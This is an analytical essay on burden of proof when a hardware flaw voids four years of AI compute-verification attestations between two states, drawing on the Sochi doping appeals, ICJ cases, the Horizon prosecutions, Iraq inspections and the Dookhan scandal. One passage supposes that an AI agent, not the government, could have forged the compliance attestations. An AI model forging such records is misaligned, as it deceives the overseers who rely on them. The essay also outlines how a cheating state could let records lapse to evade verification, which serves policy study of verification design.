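Graded wording is useful when much of the evidence has lost its value at once, because it lets B publish a suspicion without accusing A. At 10.4 per cent, B could say that the flaw raises concerns about A's second year, but not that A probably cheated. However, the American grades have no fixed probabilities and no agreed responses, so one reader in Congress can treat "probable violation" as a violation, while another can treat it as an admission that the government doesn't know.

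### The Sochi doping cases

After many drug tests from the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi were found unreliable, a tribunal had to decide the cases of individual athletes. Officials at the Games had sealed each urine sample in glass bottles whose caps they believed nobody could remove without leaving obvious damage. In 2016 Grigory Rodchenkov, who had run the laboratory at the Games, said that Russian security officers had found a way to open the bottles and that his staff had then replaced the urine with clean urine the same athletes had supplied months earlier. Richard McLaren, a Canadian law professor investigating for the World Anti-Doping Agency, concluded that the scheme was real. A Russian athlete's negative test at Sochi was therefore only weak evidence that the athlete had not doped.

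The International Olympic Committee disqualified dozens of Russian athletes from the Sochi events and banned them from all future Games. The Court of Arbitration for Sport (2018) registered 42 appeals in January 2018 and decided 39 of them on 1 February, after a six-day joint hearing. In 28 cases, it found the evidence insufficient, annulled the sanctions and reinstated the results. In the other 11, it confirmed the violation but reduced the life ban to a ban from the 2018 Games only.

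The IOC's disciplinary commission had reasoned that an athlete whose samples were in the scheme must have helped, because a swap needed clean urine from the same athlete. In the Court of Arbitration for Sport's *CAS 2017/A/5422 Aleksandr Zubkov v. International Olympic Committee (IOC)*, the panel accepted part of this reasoning. But it also had to be comfortably satisfied that Zubkov, a bobsledder, was personally and knowingly involved in particular acts that made the substitution of his own urine possible, a step the commission had skipped. The panel declined to hold athletes automatically responsible for what happened to their samples after they gave them, noting that otherwise a stranger who tampered with a bottle could make an innocent athlete guilty.

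Most of the evidence against Zubkov fell short when the panel took each item separately:

- His name was on the "Duchess List", which Rodchenkov described as an index of protected athletes who took a cocktail of steroids. But Rodchenkov had never seen any of them take it, and McLaren testified only that "most" protected athletes were on doping programmes.
- A forensic expert found scratches inside the caps and attributed them to tools. He had built his comparison set from empty bottles that his team had deliberately not closed fully, and his benchmark for ordinary wear came from 11 bottles. Nor had he ruled out damage in transport.
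- The IOC alleged that Zubkov sent photographs of his doping control forms to the people swapping samples. It had no message, image or witness to support this, and the panel refused to infer it from the existence of the scheme.
- Rodchenkov said he remembered swapping Zubkov's urine on 23 February 2014, but his diary for that day did not mention it.

People who swap urine have to match the density written on the athlete's form, and adding table salt is an easy way to raise it. Zubkov's sample from 23 February contained 847 millimoles of sodium per litre. Among male athletes at the 2010 Games in Vancouver, the average was 95.4 and the highest value was 250. The IOC's expert classed anything above 244, three standard deviations above that average, as a statistical outlier. Zubkov's own expert disputed parts of this analysis, but he said a human body cannot produce more than 600. The 13 outliers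 from Sochi all came from a few groups of Russian athletes.

DNA tests showed that the urine was only Zubkov's. Someone had therefore replaced his sample with more of his own urine, and the panel could think of no plausible way to collect it without his knowledge. It concluded that he had provided clean urine before the Games to defeat the tests. It then inferred that he had used a banned substance, since there would have been no reason to replace a sample that was already clean.

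An impossible salt level greatly raises the odds of tampering, because innocent athletes almost never produce one. The absence of anyone else's DNA did not change those odds, because the panel observed that it was equally consistent with a successful swap and with no swap. An attestation also leaves the odds of a violation unchanged if a knowing forger could have produced it as easily as an honest state.

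The case of cross-country skier Alexander Legkov was judged under two different standards of proof. His federation provisionally suspended him in December 2016. A panel of the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) upheld the suspension, with a time limit, because there was a "reasonable possibility" that he had doped at Sochi (Little, *Nine Fascinating Bits from the Legkov CAS Decision (Updated)*, 2017). When the IOC later tried to establish an actual violation, another panel cleared him. He had no impossible salt reading, and according to CAS, the circumstantial evidence could not make up for the lack of direct evidence. The IOC said it would challenge all 28 acquittals before a Swiss tribunal (The Moscow Times, *IOC to Appeal all CAS Decisions on Cleared Russian Athletes*, 2018).

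The two decisions in Legkov's case are consistent if the standard of proof is meant to vary with the consequence. A temporary suspension harms an innocent athlete less than a permanent finding, so a lower probability of guilt can justify it. An AI agreement could do the same, allowing limited and temporary measures on a reasonable possibility of breach but requiring a much higher probability for a finding of breach.

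The panel's treatment of the Duchess List poses a harder problem for the threshold W/(W+M), which is the same whether a probability comes from general facts about a group or from evidence about a person. If most protected athletes were on doping programmes, an athlete chosen at random from the list was more likely than not to be doping, and with other evidence the probability might have been quite high. The panel still wanted something that connected the scheme to Zubkov himself.

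I think the panel's instinct about sanctions is right. B's 10.4 per cent comes almost entirely from its guesses about k and p1, which would have been the same whatever A had done. If B punished A on that basis, A would have gained nothing by complying, and the next state to consider complying would have nothing to gain either. Inspections are different because they can distinguish a state that complied from one that did not. General suspicion is therefore enough reason to inspect A more closely, but a sanction should require evidence that would probably have been absent if A had complied.

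Sports Integrity Initiative (2018) drew a less favourable lesson, that the anti-doping system exists to sanction athletes and copes badly with corruption organised by institutions. States in an AI agreement differ somewhat from athletes, since a government that organised the forgery would itself be the accused. But a similar problem could arise between a government and its companies. A company in A might have forged its attestations without the government's knowledge, or the government might have forged them through a company that knew nothing. The agreement would need to specify whether A is responsible in either case. The Sochi panel's requirement of personal knowledge would be a poor model if it let a state escape responsibility by not asking questions.

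### Whether "adequate" verification is a political choice

If Daley (2026) is right in *Proving the Negative*, experts can't use the threshold formula to work out how much doubt about A's past is tolerable. Drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, he argues that technical evidence limits the range of reasonable positions but that what counts as adequate is a political decision. His example is an agreement between the United States and China much like the one between A and B, with advance declaration of training runs above a set amount of computing.

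In early 1963 the Soviet Union was offering three on-site inspections a year under a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections were useful because seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. But each number was a government's judgement of how much uncertainty it could accept, not a seismologist's calculation. The treaty that the two countries signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

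Opponents of a ban could also use genuine uncertainty. A state can muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. How well this would work depended on geology, construction and the other traces the work would leave. Opponents assumed the conditions most favourable to a cheat and treated any remaining chance of evasion as reason to reject the ban, while supporters stressed how hard evasion would be and how much a cheat stood to lose. Daley expects the same argument over computing thresholds, with some objections exposing real defects and others meant to defeat the agreement.

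He also describes a loop that makes the problem worse. States restrict access because they fear espionage, and the restrictions leave doubt about compliance. Domestic opponents cite that doubt to demand a higher standard, and meeting that standard requires more intrusive monitoring, which increases the fear of espionage. A newly discovered flaw would be very useful to anyone who wanted to keep this loop going, because it creates doubt about years that nobody can go back and monitor.

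The formula largely restates Daley's point in symbols. W and M are judgments about how much a government minds damaging an honest partner and how much it fears a secret violation. Two reasonable governments can differ by a factor of a hundred, and better chips would not settle that disagreement. With the values in the table above, B should stay in the agreement at 10.4 per cent. But if B's leaders believe that one hidden training run could give A a permanent lead, they may set M at 1,600 units instead of 20, and then B should withdraw on the same evidence. Daley notes that the incentive to accept monitoring disappears for a leader who expects an early advantage to last.

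The formula is more useful for checking whether people's positions are consistent. A legislator who was content with the agreement at 1.1 per cent and wants to leave at 10.4 per cent has implied that missing a violation is between 9 and 90 times as bad as abandoning an honest partner. If later evidence brings the figure back to 1 per cent, the same legislator should support staying or explain what has changed. Someone who wants to withdraw at any probability above zero is claiming that W, the harm of abandoning an honest partner, is zero, which few people would defend publicly.

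This would work only if the parties agreed on a schedule of responses before anyone found a flaw. At that point neither state knows whether it will be the accuser, the accused or, like A and B, both at once, so each has some reason to take W and M equally seriously. After a flaw is found, each state will know which numbers help it. Daley likewise wants the parties to agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what follows from it.

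Even then, opponents could move the argument from the threshold to the inputs. B's hawks can accept that withdrawal requires 90 per cent but say that A's intelligence services surely knew of the flaw and surely used it, and set k and p1 accordingly. Daley proposes joint tests, with threat models agreed beforehand, independent replication and published ranges of uncertainty, to make technical doubts harder to manufacture. Such tests could narrow the dispute over d, or over how often a forger leaves contradictions in the logs. They would do much less for k and p1, the two inputs that matter most, because these depend on A's secrets and intentions.

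## Presuming that parties complied

Under a presumption of compliance, B has to treat A as having kept the agreement throughout the four-year exposure window unless someone produces evidence of a violation. The flaw doesn't count as such evidence, because it shows only that A could have cheated.

The presumption can be rebuttable or conclusive. Suppose a defector arrives in year seven with the logs of an undeclared training run from year two. B could use the logs to challenge A's compliance in year two if the presumption is rebuttable, but not if it is conclusive. A conclusive presumption therefore gives A an amnesty in effect. One advantage of an amnesty is that A could open its old files without fear of what B might find. But A could also keep using and copying the model that the forbidden run produced, so a sensible amnesty would forgive the breach only if A declared the model.

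A rebuttable presumption needs a rule about how much evidence rebuts it. In a weak version, the presumption disappears once B offers some credible evidence, which A then has to answer. In a strong version, it stays until B proves a violation. In the earlier example, the unexplained electricity surge made it slightly more likely than not that A had cheated. That would probably be enough to make A answer under the weak version, but it could fall well short of proof under the strong one.

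Supporters of the presumption can make five claims: whoever alleges a breach must prove it, states act in good faith, the flaw in the evidence was nobody's fault, nobody can prove a negative, and reopening the past may destroy the agreement. They could give up one or two and still hold the position.

### Whoever alleges a breach must prove it

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) treats this as the normal rule between states, but its first judgment on the merits also made the accuser's task easier. That case arose when two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel in October 1946. Three weeks later, British minesweepers found 22 moored mines there. Britain argued that Albania had laid the mines, had connived with Yugoslavia to lay them, or at least had known about them.

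The ICJ (1949) found no evidence that Albania had laid the mines. It also found that the evidence of collusion with Yugoslavia fell short of the certainty required for so grave a charge, a standard it repeated in Bosnia's genocide case. The court refused to infer that Albania knew about the mines from its control of the waters alone, holding that such control "neither involves prima facie responsibility nor shifts the burden of proof".

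However, the court recognised that a state's exclusive control of its territory often prevents the victim from getting direct proof, so it allowed the victim "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence", provided the inferences left no room for reasonable doubt. It added that other states may ask a state to explain an unlawful act on its territory, and that it is not enough for the state to reply that it knows nothing.

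Britain won on inferences of this kind. Albania had watched the channel closely and had fired towards British cruisers there in May. After the discovery of the minefield, it protested about the British minesweepers but not about the mines, and it opened no investigation. The court's experts estimated that laying the mines would have taken at least two hours and brought the minelayers within about 500 metres of the shore. In a test on a moonless night, observers at one lookout post saw and heard a blacked-out boat. The court concluded that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge, and held Albania responsible for failing to warn the ships.

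B could ask for the same latitude, since A controls its data centres at least as closely as Albania controlled the channel. But Britain had two damaged ships and a minefield, so the court only had to infer what Albania knew about something that had certainly happened. B doesn't know whether a forbidden run took place. This also limits how much the duty to explain can help B, because the court described that duty as a response to an unlawful act. Even with the latitude allowed in Corfu Channel, B would therefore have little evidence from which to infer a violation.

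A more basic objection is that B may not be the party making a claim. A agreed to show its compliance through attestations in return for B's restraint and any other benefits of the agreement. If A wants to keep those benefits, it is claiming that it complied during the four years, and its evidence for that claim has failed. A can reply that it supplied exactly the evidence the agreement required and that B accepted it. The text of the agreement might settle this. If A's duty was to refrain from undeclared runs, B is the accuser, but if A's duty was to demonstrate compliance, A may still have to do so.

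### States act in good faith

International tribunals generally refuse to presume bad faith. In the Lake Lanoux arbitration of 1957, Spain objected to a French plan to divert water in the Pyrenees and return an equal amount before the river reached Spain. Spain feared that the works would let France cut off the water later. The tribunal said that bad faith is not presumed, and it did not accept the physical ability to break a promise as a reason to forbid the works. A could make a similar argument about the flaw, which gave it an ability to cheat that it may never have used.

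The comparison has a weakness, because Spain would have noticed if the river ran low, whereas B had no such way of noticing a forbidden run and so relied on attestations. A and B also paid for verification because neither wanted to depend on the other's good faith. Presuming good faith whenever the verification fails would seem to defeat that purpose.

A breach doesn't require bad faith by a government either, since a company or an AI agent could have forged the attestations without the government's knowledge. Presuming good faith is a fair reason not to accuse A's government of forgery, but it gives little reason to believe that no forbidden run took place in A.

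### The flaw was nobody's fault

Neither A nor B designed the flaw, and both trusted the same chips. Penalising A for that trust seems unfair, but someone has to bear the loss of the evidence, and the absence of fault is no reason to make B bear it.

One way to assign the burden of proof is to place it on the party that could have guarded against the loss of evidence most cheaply. This will usually be the prover, here A, which could have kept its own training logs for the price of storage, while B would have needed more inspections or new equipment at A's sites. A could reasonably object if B had agreed to let it delete the logs, or had turned down a second source of evidence to save money.

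The claim that the flaw is nobody's fault also assumes that A didn't know about it, which B cannot check. If A's engineers found the flaw in year two and said nothing, A is at fault from then on, even though it had no part in creating the flaw. Whether A knew is one of the two inputs that most affect B's estimate of how likely it is that A cheated, so the claim assumes a good part of what A and B are arguing about.

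### Nobody can prove a negative

A presumption of violation would require A to show that something never happened. The ICJ considered a related difficulty in the case of Ahmadou Sadio Diallo, a Guinean businessman. Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, arrested him in November 1995 and expelled him in January 1996. Guinea said that the authorities had denied him the safeguards the law required.

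In *Ahmadou Sadio Diallo* (2010), the ICJ held that the usual rule that a party must prove the facts it alleges is not absolute. When someone complains that a public authority withheld procedural guarantees, a court cannot generally expect the complainant to "prove the negative fact". An authority that followed the procedure can usually produce documents to show it. Missing documents do not always prove a failure, because some duties don't normally generate paperwork and records disappear with time. For facts of this kind, the court said, "neither party is alone in bearing the burden of proof".

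The court rejected unsupported claims from both parties. Congo said it had released Diallo after two days and arrested him again in January, but it produced no record of either event. The file contained a committal note dated 5 November and a release document dated 10 January, so the court found that Congo had held him for all 66 days in between. Guinea also alleged a new arrest on 14 January and death threats by the guards, but it had no evidence for either, and the court rejected both claims. The court accepted a second detention only from 25 January, the date Congo had admitted.

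Both of the court's considerations favoured Guinea, which would have had to prove a negative from records that Congo held. The two considerations conflict for A and B. A would have to prove a negative, and the difficulty of doing so supports presuming that it complied, but A also holds most of the records, which counts against the presumption.

The negative is also easier to prove than it sounds, because A can use compute accounting to show what its chips were doing instead. Data centres normally produce job logs, electricity bills and maintenance records, so under the reasoning in *Diallo* it seems fair to ask A for them. It would be fairer to draw conclusions from a log missing from last year than from one missing from the first month.

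A might refuse to answer on grounds of national security. Congo cited a treaty exception for "compelling reasons" of national security to justify denying Diallo a chance to contest his expulsion. The court held that Congo had to demonstrate those reasons, and found that it had offered nothing tangible. The ruling is a useful precedent against letting a state decide alone when it may withhold an answer, although an AI agreement would have its own rules on secrecy and some of A's secrets would be genuine.

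### Reopening the past may destroy the agreement

An inquiry into four years of conduct would put both states under suspicion. They might spend the next two years trading accusations when they should be replacing the flawed chips, and the agreement could collapse even if both had complied. With the illustrative values used earlier, B should stay in the agreement, so presuming compliance leads to the right decision on whether to stay.

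Refusing to examine past compliance could do as much damage. Opponents in B's legislature would reasonably ask why the government had not looked, and B's trust in the agreement might then depend on a question that its own officials could not investigate. The danger of collapse is a good reason not to declare A in breach on suspicion alone, but it hardly justifies forgoing extra inspections, which were already worthwhile at 10.4 per cent.

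A rebuttable presumption also provides little finality, because any defector, leaked memo or unusual electricity bill could reopen the dispute. A conclusive presumption would act as an amnesty and end it, so the concern for stability best supports that form, which is also the more favorable one for a state that cheated.

### The Horizon prosecutions

British courts have applied a presumption about evidence that later proved unreliable in many cases. The evidence came from Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu built and the Post Office installed in its branches. When Horizon showed money missing, the Post Office often accused the subpostmaster, the self-employed person running the branch, of theft or false accounting.

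Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 set conditions for using computer evidence in English criminal trials. As Baroness Chakrabarti summarised them in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), the party relying on the evidence had to show that nobody had used the computer improperly, that it had been working properly, and that any faults had not affected the output. According to Law Gazette, the Post Office wanted the rule repealed because a prosecution could fail on its technical requirements. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repeal in 1997, and Parliament agreed. Mason (2025), in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, argues that the commission went wrong by reasoning from simple breath-alcohol testers.

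Courts then presumed that a computer had been working correctly unless there was evidence to the contrary (Ministry of Justice, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, 2025). In theory a subpostmaster could easily rebut this, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the evidence of faults. According to Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*, the Post Office did not have to prove that Horizon worked, and it failed to disclose bugs it knew about. Chakrabarti argued that in some cases the presumption had in effect reversed the criminal burden of proof. Law Gazette reports that more than 900 subpostmasters were convicted between 1999 and 2015.

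It is less clear how much of the blame belongs to the presumption. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* also points to deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence. Computer Weekly's *Court of Appeal rejects Post Office Capture case delay request* describes two subpostmasters convicted in cases involving Capture, an older Post Office program, in 1997 and 1998, when the stricter rule in section 69 was still in force. If those convictions prove unsafe, the stricter rule did not prevent them. That rule may have required too little proof, since in 1993 the House of Lords had allowed a store detective's testimony to establish that a shop's computerised tills were reliable.

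The presumption and the failure to disclose probably made each other more harmful. Prosecutors who didn't have to show that Horizon worked had little reason to check it, and defendants who never saw the error reports could not raise a doubt about it.

In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in one judgment and upheld three in which Horizon's figures had not been essential to the prosecution. Dealing with hundreds of cases this way would have been slow, so in 2024 Parliament passed an Act that quashed most of the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland without a court examining each one. Parliament in effect gave everyone covered by the Act a conclusive presumption of innocence, including anyone who really had stolen money.

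No such Act covers Capture users. Computer Weekly reported that about 30 of their cases were under individual review in April 2026, even though an independent investigation had found a "reasonable likelihood" that the program caused accounting losses. Computer Weekly's *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* (2026) reports that the Post Office was still contesting appeals in June with evidence that it said did not depend on the software.

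The presumption was still in force in March 2026. The government had asked for evidence on reform between January and April 2025, and members of the House of Lords later proposed two amendments to the Victims and Courts Bill. The first, in February 2026, would have restored section 69. The second, in March, would have abolished the presumption and let courts admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Both were withdrawn. Lord Arbuthnot, who had campaigned for the subpostmasters, said in the March debate that he expected the minister to change the rules of criminal procedure instead, and complained that this would leave the presumption in place.

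The main objection to reform has been that a new burden could hold up prosecutions, because almost all criminal cases use some computer evidence. Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26* includes an earlier government warning to this effect. Kidron answered that evidence so widely used should not be above the law. Arbuthnot added that criminal courts have kept working in France, Germany and India, which the minister had said are all stricter.

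### Trust in a record and trust in a person

Horizon is an imperfect analogy for presuming that A complied, because its records were evidence against the subpostmasters, and trusting the computer meant distrusting them. Finding those records unreliable therefore weakened the case against the subpostmasters. A's attestations are evidence in its favour, so finding them unreliable deprives A of its main evidence that it complied.

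B should not presume that the old attestations are genuine just because chips usually work, which is roughly how courts reasoned about Horizon. But courts also should not have treated subpostmasters as thieves based on a broken system's records, and for the same reason B should not treat A as a violator based on unreliable attestations. A presumption of compliance therefore has to rest on trust in A, not on the attestations. That is a lot to ask of B, which wanted attestations because it didn't trust A enough to do without them.

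Like the subpostmasters, B needs documents that the other side holds, although they were the accused and B is the accuser. If B can rebut the presumption only with A's files, the presumption is close to conclusive in practice unless A has to hand them over. It would be fairer if A had to disclose what it knew about the flaw and when it knew it, as the Post Office should have disclosed Horizon's bugs.

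### Who benefits from lost records

The presumption benefits a state that forged its attestations far more than one that kept the agreement. The compliant state only avoids an inquiry that might have cleared it anyway. The forger keeps the forbidden model, its good standing and the other side's restraint, and can lose them only if evidence of the violation turns up.

Such a state has a strong reason to let its records lapse. It can let a retention period expire, close an old data centre, or have a contractor wipe the drives before resale, so it doesn't need to burn files, which a witness might report. An honest state has little reason to keep its records either, because B already has to treat it as compliant and storage costs money. If both kinds of state let their records lapse, B can learn almost nothing from an empty archive about which kind it is dealing with. The agreement could allow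 an adverse inference from missing records, but only if it also required states to keep them.

The presumption would also influence states before a flaw became public. A government that found one privately would know that its past attestations were likely to stand even if others later learned of the flaw. If that expectation doubled the chance that such a government would cheat, B's estimate of the probability that A had cheated would also nearly double, to 20 per cent.

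## Presuming that parties violated

Under a presumption of violation, B may treat A as having broken the agreement during the exposure window until A proves that it complied. A carries the burdens of both production and persuasion.

This is a lot to prove. Suppose A's records are honest and account for 90 per cent of its 200,000 chip-years. The missing 20,000 would have been enough for two forbidden runs, so A is still presumed in breach, even if it used all of them for permitted work such as weather forecasting. B is also presumed in breach unless its records are better.

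### Findings and precautions

B can treat A as a violator in two ways. It can make a finding of breach, which it announces and uses to justify suspending A's benefits or leaving the agreement. Or it can adopt a precautionary assumption, under which its defence planners prepare for the possibility that A has a hidden model, without claiming that it does.

Suppose B's planners worry that a hidden model could help A attack the computers that run B's power grid. B can harden those computers without asking A to prove anything. Little is lost if A is innocent, so under the threshold described earlier, even a small probability that A has such a model justifies the work.

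Some precautions are more dangerous. If B secretly trains a model to match the one it imagines A has, B has broken the agreement, and A's planners may reason the same way. A sensible rule would allow only precautions that the agreement already permits. B can take those without presuming that A violated the agreement, so anyone who argues for the presumption has to explain why B should also be able to find A in violation.

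### Only the prover holds the evidence

Many verification designs deliberately leave the evidence with the prover to protect its secrets. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya proposes network taps that record the work running on the prover's machines. The prover keeps the records. The verifier receives only signed hashes of them, but can later demand a random sample of the records for checking in a sealed environment.

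If A and B had used this design, B would have four years of hashes and A would have all the files they refer to. It would be odd to make B prove its case from files that only A can open, and A could then win by doing nothing.

This is a strong argument for making A produce the evidence it has, but a weaker one for ruling against A when its records are incomplete, because A doesn't have the missing evidence either. A may have deleted its logs in year three under a retention rule that B had approved. Other evidence was never A's. The chip maker knows who reported the flaw and when, and B's intelligence services may know more about A's data centres than they admit.

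### A hidden model cannot be taken back

Inspectors who find an illegal missile can watch a crew cut it up, but a trained model is a file, and a state that hands over one copy can keep another. If B waits until year nine for proof of a training run in year two, A will have had the model for seven years, and B cannot reverse that. Supporters of the presumption conclude that waiting for proof is too risky for B.

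But a finding of breach would not get the file back either, and A cannot surrender a model it never trained. B mostly fears what A might do with the model, and using it on a large scale takes chips. Once the parties have replaced the broken component, B can look for that use as it happens, whatever happened in year two. The old model may also have fallen behind by then, unless A kept improving it, which would have taken more hidden computing.

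These replies have limits, because a small number of chips might be enough for one damaging use, and A's engineers would keep what they learned from the run. So irreversibility does raise the loss from missing a violation, but it can also raise the loss from a false accusation. If A had complied and B drives it out of the agreement, both states may start large, unmonitored runs, and they can't take those models back either. The argument best supports urgent inspections and defensive precautions, which B can start before it knows whether A complied.

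### A harsh default makes parties keep records

A state that knows it will have to prove its compliance has a good reason to store its logs. It lacks that reason if compliance is presumed. This is probably the best argument for presuming violation, but it works only if the state knows the rule in advance. If B announces the rule in year five, B is punishing A for throwing away records that nobody had told A to keep.

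The rule also deters cheating only to the extent that compliant states can satisfy it. Cankaya uses a condition from cryptography, that cheating is deterred when the chance of detection times the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. Under a presumption of violation, a compliant state can also be found in breach. Let *v* be the chance that a violator fails to prove compliance, *h* the chance that a compliant state fails, and *L* the loss from being found in breach. Cheating raises a state's expected loss by (v − h)·L, because the state would face an expected loss of h·L even if it complied.

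Suppose, for illustration, that v is 95 per cent. If good archives keep h to 10 per cent, cheating adds 0.85·L, which deters a state whose gain from cheating is worth half of L. If the archives are poor and h is 60 per cent, cheating adds only 0.35·L, and the same state does better by cheating. A harsh default therefore deters cheating least after years in which nobody kept records, which is also when people are most likely to propose it.

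Presuming violation also gives parties reasons to hide flaws or time their disclosure. If a government laboratory in A discovers a flaw first and publishes it, A would be presumed in breach for every year the flaw existed. The laboratory's superiors would much rather keep quiet, which would leave the chips broken. Or A could fill its own archive, wait until B's has few records, and then publish. An agreement that relies on honest reports of flaws should avoid creating these incentives.

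Cankaya warns that an agreement will "quickly collapse under false positives" if the verifier treats every technical fault as a deliberate violation. He cites Iraq as an example of escalation on ambiguous evidence. He also warns that a cheat has less to fear if it can always blame a malfunction. He proposes an agreed procedure of increasing disclosure that ends by attributing the problem to either error or malice. That seems achievable when a single hash fails to match, but when a flaw affects four years of evidence, the parties may well reach the last step without being able to tell which it was.

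### Iraq, 1991 to 2003

For twelve years, Iraq had to prove that it no longer had forbidden weapons. Security Council resolution 687, which set the terms of the ceasefire after the 1991 Gulf War, required it to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. In January 2003 Hans Blix, then the chief UN weapons inspector, summarised the procedure in a statement reproduced by Al-Bab. Iraq had to declare its programmes, and inspectors would verify the declarations and supervise the destruction of whatever was banned. The Council could lift sanctions once this was complete, so missing proof counted against Iraq.

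In the summer of 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed much of what it had not declared. It broke the resolution by doing this without inspectors, and it kept few records. Until 1995 it denied having had an offensive biological weapons programme. That August Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan, and Iraq then led inspectors to a large store of documents on a farm.

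The inspectors tried to work out what was left using material balances. They estimated how much of a weapon or ingredient Iraq had made or imported, then subtracted what it had used in its war with Iran, what they had seen destroyed, and what they could confirm Iraq had destroyed on its own. Whatever remained was "unaccounted for".

For example, Iraq had declared that it used up 19,500 chemical bombs between 1983 and 1988, but an Iraqi air force document recorded 13,000 dropped. The difference was 6,500 bombs, which would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. Nobody had seen this agent, and the estimate came from subtracting one wartime count from the other. An AI agreement could easily produce a similar discrepancy. If A's records measured its 200,000 chip-years with an error of 4 per cent, the error alone would be about as large as a forbidden run.

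The Arms Control Association notes that UNSCOM, the first inspectorate in Iraq, supervised the destruction of large quantities of weapons but had much more trouble than the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in accounting for past programmes. The IAEA had no unresolved nuclear disarmament issues by December 1998. Iraq could therefore largely satisfy the burden of proof for its nuclear programme but not for its other weapons programmes, probably because a nuclear programme needs uranium and large plants, which leave more to count than a tank of bacteria does.

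Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 and returned in November 2002 under resolution 1441. In that resolution, the Security Council found Iraq in "material breach" of its obligations, gave it a final opportunity to comply, and demanded a full declaration. Iraq submitted more than 12,000 pages. The inspectors reported to the Council that their experts had found little significant new information in them about the banned weapons (United Nations, 2003).

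*Unresolved Disarmament Issues*, a 173-page document from the new inspectorate, UNMOVIC, set out on 6 March 2003 what was still open. UN News' *UN to release list of remaining tasks for complete Iraqi disarmament* reported that it had 29 clusters of issues, each ending with questions about what Iraq could do to resolve it.

Blix put the burden on Iraq but didn't treat a failure to meet it as proof of possession. In February he told the Council about the 1,000 tonnes that "one must not jump to the conclusion that they exist", but that the possibility was not excluded, according to the United Nations transcript. *Development of UK strategy and options, 1 February to 7 March 2003*, part of the report of Britain's Iraq Inquiry, quotes him as then saying that Iraq had to present the items for destruction if they existed, and credible evidence if they did not.

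Iraq had trouble with the second of these. It offered to measure the anthrax it said it had poured into the ground in 1991. Blix replied that the results would be open to interpretation, and that inspectors would still need to establish how much Iraq had made.

Others read the remainders as stockpiles. In his State of the Union address that January, President George W. Bush listed quantities of anthrax, nerve agent and other materials, and said after each that Saddam had not accounted for it. A week later Secretary of State Colin Powell told the Council that, by a conservative estimate, Iraq had 100 to 500 tons of chemical agent. The presidential commission that examined American intelligence on Iraq concluded in 2005 that analysts had in effect shifted the burden of proof and required evidence that Iraq did not have the weapons.

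The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March. In June, Blix said in the United Nations' *SC Briefing Notes 6 June 2003* (2003) that his inspectors had never found evidence of continued or resumed weapons programmes, or significant quantities of banned items, apart from one missile system. The long list of items unaccounted for had hardly changed.

The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, reported in 2004 that it had found a small number of old munitions but no stockpiles. It judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and had not resumed production. It also learned that Iraqi scientists had dumped anthrax near one of Saddam's palaces in 1991 and had been afraid to admit it. So people may hide even a true and innocent explanation because they fear their own government more than the inspectors.

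Iraq was therefore in breach of resolution 687 even though it had got rid of the weapons, because it had destroyed them in the wrong way and lied about them. That breach was serious, but people had feared a different one, that Iraq still had the weapons. An AI agreement should distinguish a failure to follow verification rules from a violation of the limits on AI itself. If A has a duty to retain logs and cannot produce them, B can fairly find a breach of that duty, but B would repeat the mistake made about Iraq if it then announced that A had trained a forbidden model.

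The pressure on Iraq may also have done some good. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Saddam wanted to rebuild his capability once sanctions ended, and sanctions and inspections probably helped to stop him. Given what anyone knew at the time, it was reasonable for American soldiers to carry protective suits into Iraq. That precaution would have been worth taking even if the probability that Iraq had chemical or biological weapons had been much too low to justify the invasion.

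The presumption is harder to defend between A and B than it was against Iraq. Iraq had used chemical weapons, hidden programmes from inspectors for years, and destroyed its stocks where nobody could count them. B has no such history to hold against A. The flaw made the evidence about every party unreliable at once, and A concealed nothing that B knows of. Iraq had also lost a war and could not impose the same presumption on its accusers, whereas A can impose it on B. Suspicion led to a false conclusion about Iraq, and the same mistake could be more unfair to A, whose only known connection to the problem is that it used the same chips as everyone else.

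### Presuming against whoever spoiled the evidence

Massachusetts courts have twice dealt with evidence spoiled by a state laboratory in thousands of cases. Both times, they applied a presumption against the state, which had produced the evidence, to whole groups of cases at once.

Annie Dookhan worked as a chemist in a state drug laboratory from 2003. According to the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's decision in *Commonwealth v. Scott* (2014), she admitted that for two or three years she had grouped samples that looked alike, tested a few and reported results for all of them. She had also turned negative samples into positive ones on at least a few occasions. She had helped test samples in an estimated 40,000 or more cases, and said she might not be able to tell which tests she had done properly.

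A defendant who wants to withdraw a guilty plea because of government misconduct must normally show that it happened in his own case. The court saw that this might be impossible here, because the misconduct "belies reconstruction". It held that if Dookhan had signed the drug certificate as one of the two chemists, the defendant was entitled to a conclusive presumption that serious misconduct had occurred in his case.

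Rakim Scott, who had admitted to possessing cocaine, still had to show a reasonable probability that he would have gone to trial if he had known about Dookhan. The court explained that he should easily be able to get the facts about his own decision, unlike the facts about what she had done. It thus divided the burden according to who could realistically find the evidence, which applies the argument from control more carefully than giving one side the whole burden.

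By 2016 prosecutors had identified more than 20,000 defendants who had not sought relief. They sent about 21,000 letters, which had a poor Spanish translation and didn't mention a right to a lawyer. Seven weeks later defendants had filed 20 motions. In *Bridgeman v. District Attorney for the Suffolk District* (2017), the defendants' lawyers asked the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court to throw out all the convictions. The court refused because that would have meant presuming that the misconduct had made a difference in every case.

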